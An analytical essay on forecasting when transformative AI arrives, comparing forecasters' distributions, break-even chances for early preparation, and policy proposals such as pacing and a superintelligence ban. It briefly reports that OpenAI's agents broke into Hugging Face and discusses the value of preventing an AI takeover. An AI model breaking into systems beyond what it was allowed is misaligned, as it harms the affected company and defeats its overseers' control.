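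Vague wording can make it impossible to tell how much two forecasts differ. Anthropic forecast powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research, which thinks events will clearly falsify that forecast by the middle of that year, asked what probability Anthropic attached to it. Some statements by Anthropic and Amodei, such as "we expect", sound like more than 50 percent, but others are harder to interpret. Redwood gives the forecast a 6 percent chance, so Anthropic's odds were about 16 times Redwood's if it meant 50 percent, but less than three times Redwood's if it meant something like 15 percent.

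People can also agree about what will happen in the near term and disagree about what it means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Someone with a later date may still expect the same gains but consider benchmarks a poor guide to progress. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, a company that Erdil co-founded. Comparing their full distributions would not settle this disagreement.

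Ord's claim therefore holds up best for public arguments, where headlines and slogans compare one forecast's mode with another's median, or what one person thinks possible with what another expects. Forecasters who have published their probabilities still disagree a good deal. In the 2023 dialogue, their probabilities for AGI by 2027 ranged from 6 to 50 percent. Nobody has measured how much of the wider argument comes from mismatched comparisons and how much from real disagreement, so "a substantial amount" is Ord's impression, though the reporting on *AI 2027* makes it believable.

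### Ways to state a forecast

Any short summary of a distribution leaves something out. To illustrate, the table shows how the forecasts of A and B, who both have a ten percent date three years away, would look in several formats.

| Format | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 6 years | 25 years |
| 20 and 80 percent dates | 3.8 and 9.5 years | 6.2 and 101 years |
| Quartiles (25, 50 and 75 percent) | 4.2, 6 and 8.6 years | 8.2, 25 and 76 years |
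| 10 and 90 percent dates | 3 and 12 years | 3 and 208 years |
| Chance in years 0–4, 4–8, 8–12 and later | 23%, 47%, 20%, 10% | 13%, 11%, 8%, 67% |

Two dates can be enough to show that a forecast is wide. Vasco Grilo has proposed giving the 20 and 80 percent dates, which for Kokotajlo would be around the end of 2027 and some time after the start of 2037. These dates show that he is very uncertain, but they leave out his median and how his probability is spread before the 20 percent date. This format also does not show that A and B agree about the next three years.

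Quartiles add the median but start even later, at 25 percent. One commenter on Ord's essay recommended them because American universities already report the middle half of their students' admission test scores this way, and teenagers and their parents seem to understand it. The reader who had asked for advice doubted this, saying that three numbers would be more confusing than two for over 90 percent of people. The 10 and 90 percent dates that Ord prefers do show what A and B have in common, but they depend on the ends of the forecast, where the choice of estimation method matters most.

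Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term, with 28 percent for this term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after, and 24 percent for everything later. Policymakers can easily relate this division to decisions because they can picture who might be in office. Ord uses it to show that anyone who planned only for the most likely term would give up both their protection against early arrival and the opportunities that a late one would bring. If top-expert AI hasn't arrived by January 2029, and nothing else has changed, the chance that it comes during the term starting then rises from 35 percent to 35 out of 72, or 49 percent.

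This format hides timing within each term. The 28 percent doesn't show that Kokotajlo's ten percent date is 2027, and the final 24 percent includes arrivals in both 2038 and 2150. Broad periods can even reverse a comparison. In the table, A seems more worried than B about the next four years, but over the next two years B's chance is 6 percent and A's is 2 percent. The boundaries also mean less to a reader in India or Brazil.

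Verbal descriptions reach more people than any of these. When asked how to explain timelines to friends who don't think in distributions, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters "can't rule out" arrival before 2030 and consider it probable by 2040. This wording usefully includes both an early date and a likely one. But "can't rule out" could mean 1 percent or 30 percent, and a government might respond very differently to each. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post recommended agreeing in advance on a range of percentages for each such phrase, including "probably". That would work only if the audience knew the ranges too.

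## Why do safety arguments need only a modest chance of early arrival?

Most preparations for transformative AI take years, so people have to start them before they know when AI will arrive. Whether a preparation is worth starting depends on the money and effort it takes, the harm it would prevent, and the chance that AI arrives before a later start would be ready, not on the median date. Someone who thinks AI is probably decades away can therefore support acting now if she gives early arrival a modest chance.

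### The break-even chance

Suppose a preparation costs C and has a lead time of L years. If AI is more than L years away, there is still time to begin later. If it is closer than that, people who wait will not be ready, while people who start today will have at least part of the preparation in place. Let D be the expected loss that this head start averts, and let F(L) be the chance that AI arrives within L years. Starting today is worthwhile when

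F(L) × D > C

Dividing by D shows that F(L) must be higher than C/D, the break-even chance. A measure that costs $1 billion and averts an expected loss of $20 billion if AI comes early has a break-even chance of 5 percent. If it averts only $4 billion, the break-even chance is 25 percent.

The table applies this to Forecasters A and B, who both see a ten percent chance of arrival within three years but have medians of 6 and 25 years.

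| Lead time | A's chance of arrival by then | B's chance of arrival by then | Who starts if the break-even chance is 5% | Who starts if it is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2% | 6% | Only B | Neither |
| 3 years | 10% | 10% | Both | Neither |
| 5 years | 37% | 17% | Both | Only A |
| 10 years | 83% | 29% | Both | Both |

Two people with the same ten percent date won't necessarily support the same policies. A and B agree about every preparation with a three-year lead time. With a five-year lead time, both start a measure whose break-even chance is 5 percent, but only A starts one whose break-even chance is 25 percent. With a two-year lead time and a break-even chance of 5 percent, only B starts the measure, even though B has the later median.

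The rule assumes that a half-finished preparation does some good, which isn't always true. A treaty that nobody has ratified may prevent nothing, in which case starting today doesn't help if AI arrives within the lead time of L years. The benefit of starting today then depends on the chance that AI arrives after a preparation begun today would be ready but before one begun later would be. If the alternative is to wait two years, that chance is F(L + 2) − F(L). For a one-year lead time, it is 10 percent on A's forecast and 7 percent on B's. For a three-year lead time, it is 27 percent and 7 percent. This formula still doesn't use the median, but it depends on more than the earliest part of the forecast.

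Some preparations, such as training inspectors and improving computer security, would also be useful if AI came late, say in 2045, so the rule can understate the case for starting. The rule can also overstate that case, because some problems can wait. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on the challenges that very fast AI progress would bring, discusses when people can leave a problem until they have advanced AI that shares their aims and can help solve it. Starting early on such a problem averts little, so D is small.

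D combines three estimates: how likely an unprepared arrival is to go badly, how bad the result would be, and how much of the danger the preparation removes. People with the same forecast can disagree about any of them.

### From Russell's aliens to a 10 percent deadline

One of the best-known arguments for preparing early doesn't depend on a chance of early arrival. It comes from *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. As TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells it, an alien civilization emails humanity, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years", and gets an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. The aliens are certain to come and are decades away, but ignoring them is still foolish because getting ready might take decades too.

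In his review *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Russell as giving a timeline of "say eighty years", which Russell thought more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. Russell added that superintelligent AI could arrive quite suddenly if it needed only one conceptual breakthrough. Hanson understood him to be saying that there was still a lot of time, and asking only for a few people to look into the problem.

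In his 2016 post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy would make AI risk a priority. He gave transformative AI a chance of "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness" of arriving within twenty years. He thought the stakes were so much higher than in the other policy areas his organisation had looked at that they more than made up for a 90 percent chance that the work would not matter in that period.

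He chose twenty years because philanthropy can take that long to grow new research fields and institutions, so this was his lead time in the terms used above. He wrote that he would still have funded work on AI risk if the chance of AI arriving that soon had been negligible, but with a lower priority. The possibility of early arrival also changed his mind about which work could help. He had previously put significant weight on the idea that the field would have changed too much by the time advanced AI arrived for any technical research done in 2016 to be relevant. He now thought that objection was much weaker if AI came within twenty years, the scenario that worried him most.

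In his 2021 essay *AI Timelines*, which has the same title as the 2023 dialogue, Karnofsky put the chance of arrival by 2036, when the original twenty years run out, at more than 10 percent. He argued that there was no time to wait for experts to agree. He asked readers to imagine that greenhouse gas emissions had only recently started rising and that climate science did not exist yet. Waiting decades for the field to develop before cutting emissions, he said, would be a very bad idea.

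Greg Colbourn (2022) argued in *AGI x-risk timelines*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, that by default people should aim to be ready by their 10 percent date, because planning around the median meant gambling with a huge number of lives. He called a 10 percent chance of AGI within ten years "crunch time". He also changed Russell's story, in which aliens are certain to arrive. In his version, astronomers see an object that they think has a 10 percent chance of being a spacecraft, with the landing 10 to 15 years away.

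When a commenter doubted that experts agreed on a 10 percent chance within ten years, Colbourn cited Karnofsky's figure of more than 10 percent within fourteen years. Colbourn estimated that this meant about 6 or 7 percent within ten years, and said the difference would hardly change what he did. He was proposing to spend 100 to 1,000 times as much on the problem, so the rough size of the chance mattered more to him than its exact value.

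Colbourn's second post, *AI Risk timelines* (January 2026), has a much closer deadline. It puts the ten percent date in 2026 itself, using a combination of forecasts from Metaculus and two other forecasting sites. In 2022 he had wanted researchers to solve alignment (the problem of making AI's aims match human ones) by the deadline. He didn't think they could do that within a year, so he now called for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI.

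A treaty like that could easily take more than a year to negotiate. If the ten percent date is only months away, it is effectively too late to have one in place by then. There may still be a strong case for starting, but it depends on the chance that AI arrives after the treaty could be in force.

Commenters also questioned what the 10 percent referred to. One of the Metaculus questions behind it defines "weak AGI" as a system that can pass a Turing test, a set of language puzzles, the maths section of a standard school exam, and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. One commenter argued that a system could pass all four tests without being able to do anything dangerous. Colbourn answered that a single system has to pass them all, so it would be general enough to do many other things. He also added a step missing from the post, that AGI would automate AI research and quickly lead to superintelligence.

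The rule works only if F and D describe the same event. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a system passes the four tests this year, and one in five such systems would quickly lead to superintelligence. The chance to compare with the cost of a treaty is then 2 percent.

The philosopher Richard Chappell's argument needs a much lower probability of early arrival. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), he reasons that humanity will develop superintelligence eventually, and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 percent chance of its arriving within five years. Since nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it for long, he concludes that the risk calls for urgent investigation and precautions. He leaves open which precautions, because he is mainly answering philosophers who don't think the subject is worth discussing. That makes his case easier to make, since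 research demands much less than a worldwide ban.

### Why 10 percent?

In his essay on broad timelines, Ord uses the example of a volcano. A mayor hears that there is a 20 percent chance of an eruption next to her town next year. She decides to carry on as if it won't happen, since the experts also consider that outcome credible. Ord compares her to a government minister who hears how uncertain AI forecasts are and picks whichever date suits him. Which measures the mayor should take instead depends on what each one costs. The figures in this table are invented.

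| Measure | Cost | Expected loss averted if the volcano erupts | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sirens and evacuation maps | $1 million | $400 million | 0.25% |
| Buses on standby all year | $30 million | $600 million | 5% |
| Moving everyone away for the year | $500 million | $1 billion | 50% |

How likely early arrival must be to justify a response depends on how drastic the response is. If a volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting, the mayor of a nearby town should buy sirens and hire buses, but she shouldn't evacuate. At 1 percent, she should buy only the sirens. Similarly, setting up a small research programme might make sense if the chance of AI arriving early is 1 percent or less, while halting AI development for years might need a far higher chance.

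Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, argues that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about its safety the way experts disagree about AI. As quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, a 2026 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, he describes experts as disagreeing over whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilization or one above 90 percent. Closing a bridge at 2 percent makes sense partly because drivers can usually take another route. There is no obvious other way to get the benefits of advanced AI, so stopping it would mean giving up more, although the possible loss from continuing is also larger.

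The 10 percent threshold seems to be mostly a convention. Surveys ask researchers for their 10, 50 and 90 percent dates, so a 10 percent date is often available. Ten percent was also the highest chance Karnofsky could defend with even moderate confidence in 2016. And it is large enough to worry people without requiring them to believe anything extreme. *AI xrisk*, a personal blog post, is unusually open about this. It puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2029 at 80 percent but argues only for at least 10 percent, because its author hopes that anyone who really accepted 10 percent would act.

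A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* criticised the habit of giving only a lower bound, using Karnofsky's 2016 figures as an example. The commenter thought this habit had led people in effective altruism to understate AI risk in public for years. A lower bound also limits how readers can use the number. "At least 10 percent" is enough to justify a measure that breaks even at 5 percent, but it doesn't help someone decide on a measure that breaks even at 30 percent.

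Using the 10 percent date as a deadline means accepting a 10 percent chance of being too late. A and B would both have three years, but that shared date depends on the choice of 10 percent as much as on their forecasts. If they accepted only a 1 percent chance, A would have about 20 months and B about six months, because B's forecast is so wide. If they accepted 25 percent, A would have a little over four years and B a little over eight.

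A survey can ask people to compare a risk with the level they find acceptable, without choosing that level for them. The Institute for Security and Technology took this approach when it surveyed 111 American national security practitioners and policymakers between April and July 2026. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that over half put the risk of people losing control of AI, with potentially catastrophic results, at or above the level they considered acceptable. Most respondents also expected AGI-like systems within a few years, so the survey doesn't show whether a modest chance of early arrival would have been enough to worry them.

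### Is this Pascal's mugging?

Some critics think the argument for AI safety works like the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, because it multiplies a small chance by an enormous loss, the end of humanity. In the thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a large reward in return. You don't believe him, but he can keep raising the reward until even a minuscule chance that he is honest seems to justify handing over the money.

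A 10 percent chance of early arrival is not minuscule, and neither is a 1 percent chance. But the critics can reasonably point out that the relevant chance is the chance that the preparation makes the difference. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI arrives within the lead time, a 10 percent chance that an unprepared arrival kills everyone, and the preparation removes 1 percent of that danger. The preparation then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving humanity.

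A 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everyone is small, but the argument doesn't need astronomical stakes. If we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today and value each life at $1 million, well below the figure rich countries use to assess safety rules, that chance is worth $800 billion. If the chance of early arrival is 1 percent instead of 10 percent, the value falls to $80 billion, which is still a lot of money for research and inspections. The weakest input is the share of the danger that a given preparation would remove, since nobody has good evidence about it.

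Some people give early arrival a chance of far less than 1 percent. One essay is titled *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. A commenter on Colbourn's second post gave AGI by the end of 2035 a chance of much less than 1 in 10,000, and found the post no more credible than a claim that possibly hostile aliens had a 10 percent chance of landing that year. Even at 1 in 10,000, the preparation is worth $800 million by the same calculation. The critics have a stronger point here, because the calculation always justifies spending something, however unlikely the event. It therefore can't be used to decide when a possibility is too speculative to consider, and most people use judgement for that decision.

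The disagreement in the comments under Chappell's post was mainly about whether that judgement could rule out 1 percent. One critic argued that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade starts far below 1 percent, and that present systems are no evidence against this because they lack abilities a superintelligence would need. He compared current excitement to that of the 1840s, when Luigi Menabrea and Ada Lovelace wrote about Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, a hundred years before anyone built a general-purpose digital computer. Chappell answered that Lovelace and Menabrea should have thought rapid progress unusually likely in their time, and that they could have done so while being about 99 percent sure of hitting an obstacle soon. The critic agreed that they should have allowed a credible chance, but thought superintelligence was a much more extreme claim.

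Another commenter asked whether Chappell's reasoning would also require giving Hinduism a 1 percent chance of being true, since far more professors believe in it than in near-term AGI and the stakes are also large. A third replied that AGI, unlike the supernatural, doesn't conflict with known physics, and that several of the world's largest companies are trying to build it. As a rough starting point, he spread a 25 percent chance of AGI evenly over the next hundred years, which gives 2.5 percent per decade. He then divided that by five for the coming decade and thought the resulting 0.5 percent was still worth worrying about. He admitted that 25 percent might be much too high.

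The critic's other objection would apply even if the chance of early arrival were 1 percent. He argued that nobody can do useful safety research on a technology that doesn't exist, and that AI companies, universities and some governments already pay attention to the risk. In the formula, he is claiming that D is close to zero for the measures on offer. Chappell replied that he didn't know enough about AI safety research to judge. That is a fair answer from a philosopher, but the argument for spending money depends on whether the research works, because preparation that does nothing isn't worth funding however likely early arrival is.

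### What preparation can cost

A preparation can also do harm, especially if AI doesn't come early. A law written for the systems of 2026 might be a poor fit for those of 2040 and hard to repeal. Let R be the harm a measure does when AI fails to arrive within the lead time. The measure is then worth starting when

F(L) × D > C + (1 − F(L)) × R

which means that F(L) has to be higher than (C + R)/(D + R). Take the measure that costs $1 billion and averts $20 billion. If it does no harm when AI comes late, it breaks even at 5 percent. If it does $5 billion of harm in that case, it breaks even at 24 percent. Over a five-year lead time, A would still start it and B would not. They agreed about the harmless version, so what separates them is the cost of being wrong. This is one reason to prefer measures that do little damage if their assumptions fail, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

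Karnofsky raised this concern in 2016 while arguing for more work on AI risk. He worried that efforts to draw attention to the risks had already led to some inaccurate media coverage, which could encourage premature or counterproductive regulation. He also expected AI to do a great deal of good, for example through better medical diagnosis and faster science, and budgets don't count the harm of delaying those benefits.

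*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for working hard to gain the ability to steer or restrain AI development when safety requires it. It also says supporters should accept that restraint involves real trade-offs, which could count against the particular restraints available as people learn more.

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne raise the more radical objection that safety work could make a catastrophe worse if AI systems are bound to fail eventually, because it might postpone the failure until the systems are more powerful. If they are right, D is negative for that kind of work, and a higher chance of early arrival weakens the case for it. Their conclusion depends heavily on failure being inevitable. Someone who thinks safety work can prevent failure altogether, or who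 expects people to learn from small failures, has little reason to accept it.

### What the policy documents assume

A proposal needs a greater than 50% chance of early arrival only if its cost, plus any harm it does if AI comes late, is large compared with the loss it would prevent. If it would do no such harm, it needs those odds only if its cost is more than half of that loss. Few well-known proposals clearly meet this condition.

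Part of Anthropic's March 2025 submission to the White House probably depends on more than a modest chance of early arrival. The company told the government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, a forecast that Redwood Research later criticised. Its requests included a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power capacity for AI by 2027. Building that much so quickly is very expensive, and the hurry makes sense mainly if demand for AI is about to grow enormously. Demand could grow that fast without transformative AI, but a modest chance of such growth wouldn't justify the expense.

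The submission also recommended that the government test AI models for national security risks and that AI companies improve their security. These measures are much cheaper and don't depend on Anthropic's forecast being right. A reader who accepted Redwood's 6 percent estimate could still support both. Anthropic's date made the submission more urgent than these recommendations required, and will make it easier to dismiss if the date passes.

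The letter "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of leading AI companies published in July 2026, bases its request on the possibility that AI research will soon be automated. The signatories write that AI companies "could be close" to automating it, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary".

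People with very different median dates could sign the letter for the same reason, and several signatories were explicit about how little they were assuming. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know "whether or when" it might be necessary to slow AI development, but that having no plan for it would be negligent. His colleague Jason Wolfe thought the tools might never be used, but considered the work urgent because many experts thought an intelligence explosion plausible within two years. OpenAI endorsed the letter while saying only that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

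Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, expected a coordinated slowdown to be difficult and to raise problems with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. If companies and governments start working on these problems only once they want to slow down, they will probably be too late.

In the post that reprints the letter, Mowshowitz explains that he had long favoured building the ability to slow AI down. But until OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face that month, he had thought it premature to force companies to slow. The same forecast could support the first measure and not the second, because building that ability is far less burdensome than using it.

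Others want a slowdown to begin now. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to agree "immediately" on a way to pace their work, and to keep to it until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capabilities. A slowdown would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones, so its break-even chance is higher than that of the tools. But if the lawmakers think the race could end in catastrophe, a chance of early arrival well below half may be enough to justify a delay of a year or two.

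In *The Problem*, its 2025 summary of the danger, MIRI says it would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. The first claim supports urgency even if the chance of such an early arrival is modest. The second is close to a claim about the median date, and mostly helps persuade readers who would otherwise assume the problem is for a later generation.

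Some proposals set a condition instead of a date. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, reported that scientists, celebrities and politicians called in October 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable. Whether the ban is a good idea doesn't depend on when superintelligence becomes possible. If it is fifty years away, the ban restricts very little in the meantime. The forecast does affect how soon governments need to pass the ban and build the means to enforce it.

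Pacing, too, is described in terms of capability levels. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) defines it as moderating when developers build AI systems "above a specified capability level". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that companies may have to pace AI so that society has time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". Both descriptions would make sense to someone who expects those levels in 2028 or in 2050.

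*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the most widely backed document, brought together more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. It makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources confirms on its page *International AI safety report 2026*. The report does describe an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. In the formula, the first danger is R and the second is D. The report also covers harms that AI is already causing, and the case for dealing with those doesn't depend on a forecast of transformative AI.

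A press release on the report, carried by the news agency AAP, lists "dangerous capability thresholds" and "if-then" safety commitments among the practical approaches to managing AI risk. In an if-then commitment, a company promises that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will put certain safeguards in place before going further. The promise includes no date, so people who expect short timelines and people who expect long ones can support the same commitment.

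The safeguards still take time to build. If protecting a model from theft by a foreign government takes two years, a company that starts when a model crosses the threshold will have to stop for two years or break its promise. To avoid that choice, it has to begin the work once the chance of crossing the threshold within two years exceeds the break-even chance, and it needs a forecast to estimate that chance.

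## Which decisions depend on the rest of the forecast?

A ten percent date is often enough to decide whether to start a cheap preparation with a short lead time. But many responses to transformative AI take longer to become useful. Their value depends on the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they are ready, and two forecasters with the same ten percent date can disagree greatly about that chance.

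### How much of a slow project survives

Ord gives the example of writing a book. After *The Precipice* came out, he thought there wasn't enough time for another one, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and publish it, and at least another year for it to influence anyone. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. If the book is worthless in that case and keeps its full value otherwise, its expected value is about 80 percent of what it would be without that risk.

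The table repeats the calculation for projects of other lengths and for Forecasters A and B, who share a ten percent date but have medians of 6 and 25 years. Ord's column uses a lognormal curve through his ten percent date and median.

| Years until the project pays off | Value left on Ord's forecast | Value left on A's forecast | Value left on B's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
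| 5 | 79% | 63% | 83% |
| 10 | 57% | 17% | 71% |
| 20 | 32% | 1% | 55% |

A and B should make the same decision about a three-year project. A should choose a ten-year project over one that helps immediately only if the ten-year project would do nearly six times as much good. For B, 1.4 times as much is enough.

Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off would find that it was still the best about half the time after allowing for AI, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. On his forecast, a ten-year project has to be about 1.8 times as good as an immediate one, so the guess is reasonable, but it would be much too optimistic for A.

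The calculation leaves out that most projects do some good before they reach their full effect, so they wouldn't lose all their value if AI arrived early. On the other hand, it also leaves out that Ord expects AI safety and governance to be more neglected now than later, which makes direct work on them more valuable today. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

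### Preparing for late arrival

The projects Ord has in mind include founding research fields and organisations, building movements, training students, doing foundational research and working up to a senior position in government. Most of them would do less good than quicker options over three years, but they can grow over longer periods by attracting other people. In 2009, he and Will MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he estimates that this has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have. He also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to found AI governance, a field Ord had never heard of. Hundreds of people now work in it.

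These are successes picked in hindsight, so they don't show what a typical new organisation achieves. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares the value of work aimed at different arrival dates and gives a more ordinary growth rate. It estimates that the effective altruism community, from which much of the AI safety field came, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Over ten years, that multiplies a community's resources by 2.6 to 9.3. B needs a multiple of only 1.4 to justify waiting ten years, so even 10 percent annual growth is enough. A needs a multiple of nearly six, which requires growth of about 19 percent a year.

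Ord also argues that a late arrival would happen in a very different world. By 2035, the leading AI companies may have collapsed in a financial bust, and China may have built its own advanced chip industry. Unemployment caused by AI could have changed what voters will accept. He notes that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, didn't exist nine years before he wrote. He concludes that people who take late arrival seriously should be more open to approaches that wouldn't work today, and less willing to compromise their values to please whoever currently runs companies and governments.

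He recommends a portfolio that gives early arrival somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared if AI arrives early. He thinks governments, universities and civil society give it far too little attention, while people who already work on AI risk may give it too much. He says the latter group hedges strongly against early arrival and might even be betting on it, although he isn't sure because nobody has a full picture of what they are all doing.

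Tsvi is more certain. He thinks efforts to reduce existential risk lean fairly strongly towards plans that help if AGI comes within ten years, at the expense of plans that help if it takes longer. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he urged people to also work on what would save humanity if AGI came in 20 or 50 years.

One of Ord's readers disagreed about the community's hedging, arguing that there was too much research on alignment and too little work on delaying AI, which matters more if there may not be enough time to solve alignment. The reader added that many researchers study other problems raised by advanced AI as if there were plenty of time, and that almost none of their reports address how anyone would solve those problems if AI came soon. A community can therefore discuss early arrival constantly and still do work that helps only if it has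 a decade.

### The argument for concentrating on early arrival

In the main reply under Ord's essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agrees that forecasts should be broad, but he thinks most people, or at least most of the available talent, should concentrate on early arrival.

Greenblatt's main reason is that a given amount of work can change the outcome more when it is aimed at early arrival. That work is more neglected now, and it is easier to plan for a world that still looks much like today's. He also thinks early arrival is riskier, and that most work does more good when the risk is higher. He adds that people tend to think more clearly about a near and concrete future.

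Greenblatt also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain useful, and generally not to do much harm, if AI comes late. Work aimed at late arrival seems to him less useful if AI comes early. Finally, he thinks early arrival is quite likely. He puts the chance that AI research is fully automated at about 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five. This milestone should come before transformative AI as Ord defines it, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. If a book had to take effect before that milestone, it would keep only half of its value on Greenblatt's forecast.

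A simple calculation shows how the three reasons fit together. Let *p* be the chance that AI arrives within five years. Suppose late-focused work achieves 1 unit of good if AI arrives after that and nothing if it arrives sooner. Early-focused work achieves *E* units if AI arrives within five years, and a fraction *t* of a unit if it doesn't. Early-focused work is the better choice when

*E* > (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)/*p*

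| Forecast | Chance of arrival within five years | *E* needed if nothing carries over | *E* needed if half carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt (full automation of AI research) | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Forecaster A | 37% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Ord | 20% | 4 | 2 |
| Forecaster B | 17% | 5 | 2.5 |

On Greenblatt's forecast, early-focused work is the better choice even if it has no extra leverage, as long as some of it is still useful if AI arrives later. To favor it, someone with Ord's forecast has to believe that it does at least twice as much good in its own scenario, even if half of it carries over. Greenblatt gives no figure for the leverage, and separate figures for each type of work would be more realistic. Leverage also falls as people follow his advice, because early arrival becomes less neglected.

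Another commenter doubted that early-focused work does little harm if AI comes late. The commenter cited AI companies, including Anthropic, that justify building the most advanced systems by saying that AGI may come soon and that they would handle it more safely than others. If AGI doesn't come soon, these companies have still sped it up. Someone else replied that they would race whatever their justification, so Greenblatt's advice makes no difference to them.

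Forethought's note, published two months before Ord's essay, challenges the leverage argument in another way. It points out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. Its two writers separately estimated how good the future would be, assuming no takeover, if AI research were fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. One gave scores of 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, and the other gave 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043.

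The score for 2035 is 29 percent higher than the score for 2027 on one set of estimates and 54 percent higher on the other. Leaving aside how likely each scenario is, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is therefore worth as much as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. The scores for 2027 are lower than for 2035 mainly because a very fast transition could leave a handful of people in control of the world, and the scores for 2045 are lower mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then.

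The numbers are rough guesses, and the note says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could have put 2027 first. Its practical advice depends more on what people have to offer. It suggests that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately focus on the early scenario, and that funders focus on dates closer to 2035, because it takes time to set up projects that can use large sums well. For people trying to improve the future beyond avoiding a takeover, it suggests 2045. Of the arguments against his view, Greenblatt is most sympathetic to this last one, though he doesn't currently accept it.

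Some people plan for a later date than they expect because they think only late arrivals can go well. One forum writer gave AGI a 70 percent chance of arriving within 20 years but planned for a date around 30 years away. The writer reasoned that if humanity succeeds in aligning AI, it will probably have done so partly by gaining extra time, through an agreement to hold off or with the help of a limited AI. Somebody still has to gain that time, and the writer considered that work urgent. A commenter objected to planning around any single median and recommended preparing seriously for more than one outcome.

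### Projects that take twenty years

The rest of the forecast matters most for the slowest projects. Tsvi advocates one of them, reprogenetics, which means choosing or changing the genes of future children. He hopes it would produce many exceptionally intelligent people who could solve alignment or find another way to avoid catastrophe. The children would need 15 to 20 years to grow up. In his *FAQ* (2026), he accepts that reprogenetics would be "almost totally useless" if AGI came within 15 years, but argues that it is still worth funding.

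His argument is about what happens if the project brings a lasting solution forward, for example from 50 years away to 40. That helps only if AGI would otherwise have arrived in the decade between, so the gain is the probability of arrival in that decade. Tsvi works this out for two forecasts with a constant hazard rate, a fixed chance of arrival each year if it hasn't happened yet. With a 5 percent hazard rate, the median is less than 14 years away, and the gain is

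0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5 percent

With a 10 percent hazard rate, which he calls extremely aggressive, the median is less than 7 years away and the gain is about 1 percent. He considers even a one-point reduction in existential risk very valuable.

B's forecast gives the same decade a probability of about 5 percent, and A's gives it about 0.02 percent. The project is therefore worth more than 200 times as much to B, although A and B have the same ten percent date. Knowing the median isn't enough either. A's forecast has about the same median as one with a 10 percent hazard rate, but it gives that decade only about a fiftieth of the probability. The decision depends on the far right of the distribution, which forecasters have usually thought about least.

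These gains are also upper limits, because they assume that the solution is certain to work and that AGI is certain to be catastrophic if it arrives first. One commenter on Tsvi's ideas suggested that having more brilliant people might just mean AGI gets built faster. Tsvi replied that progress on alignment probably takes more brainpower than progress on AGI, so having more brilliant people should help safety more. He based this partly on his own failure to make progress on alignment, and said he didn't expect it to persuade others much.

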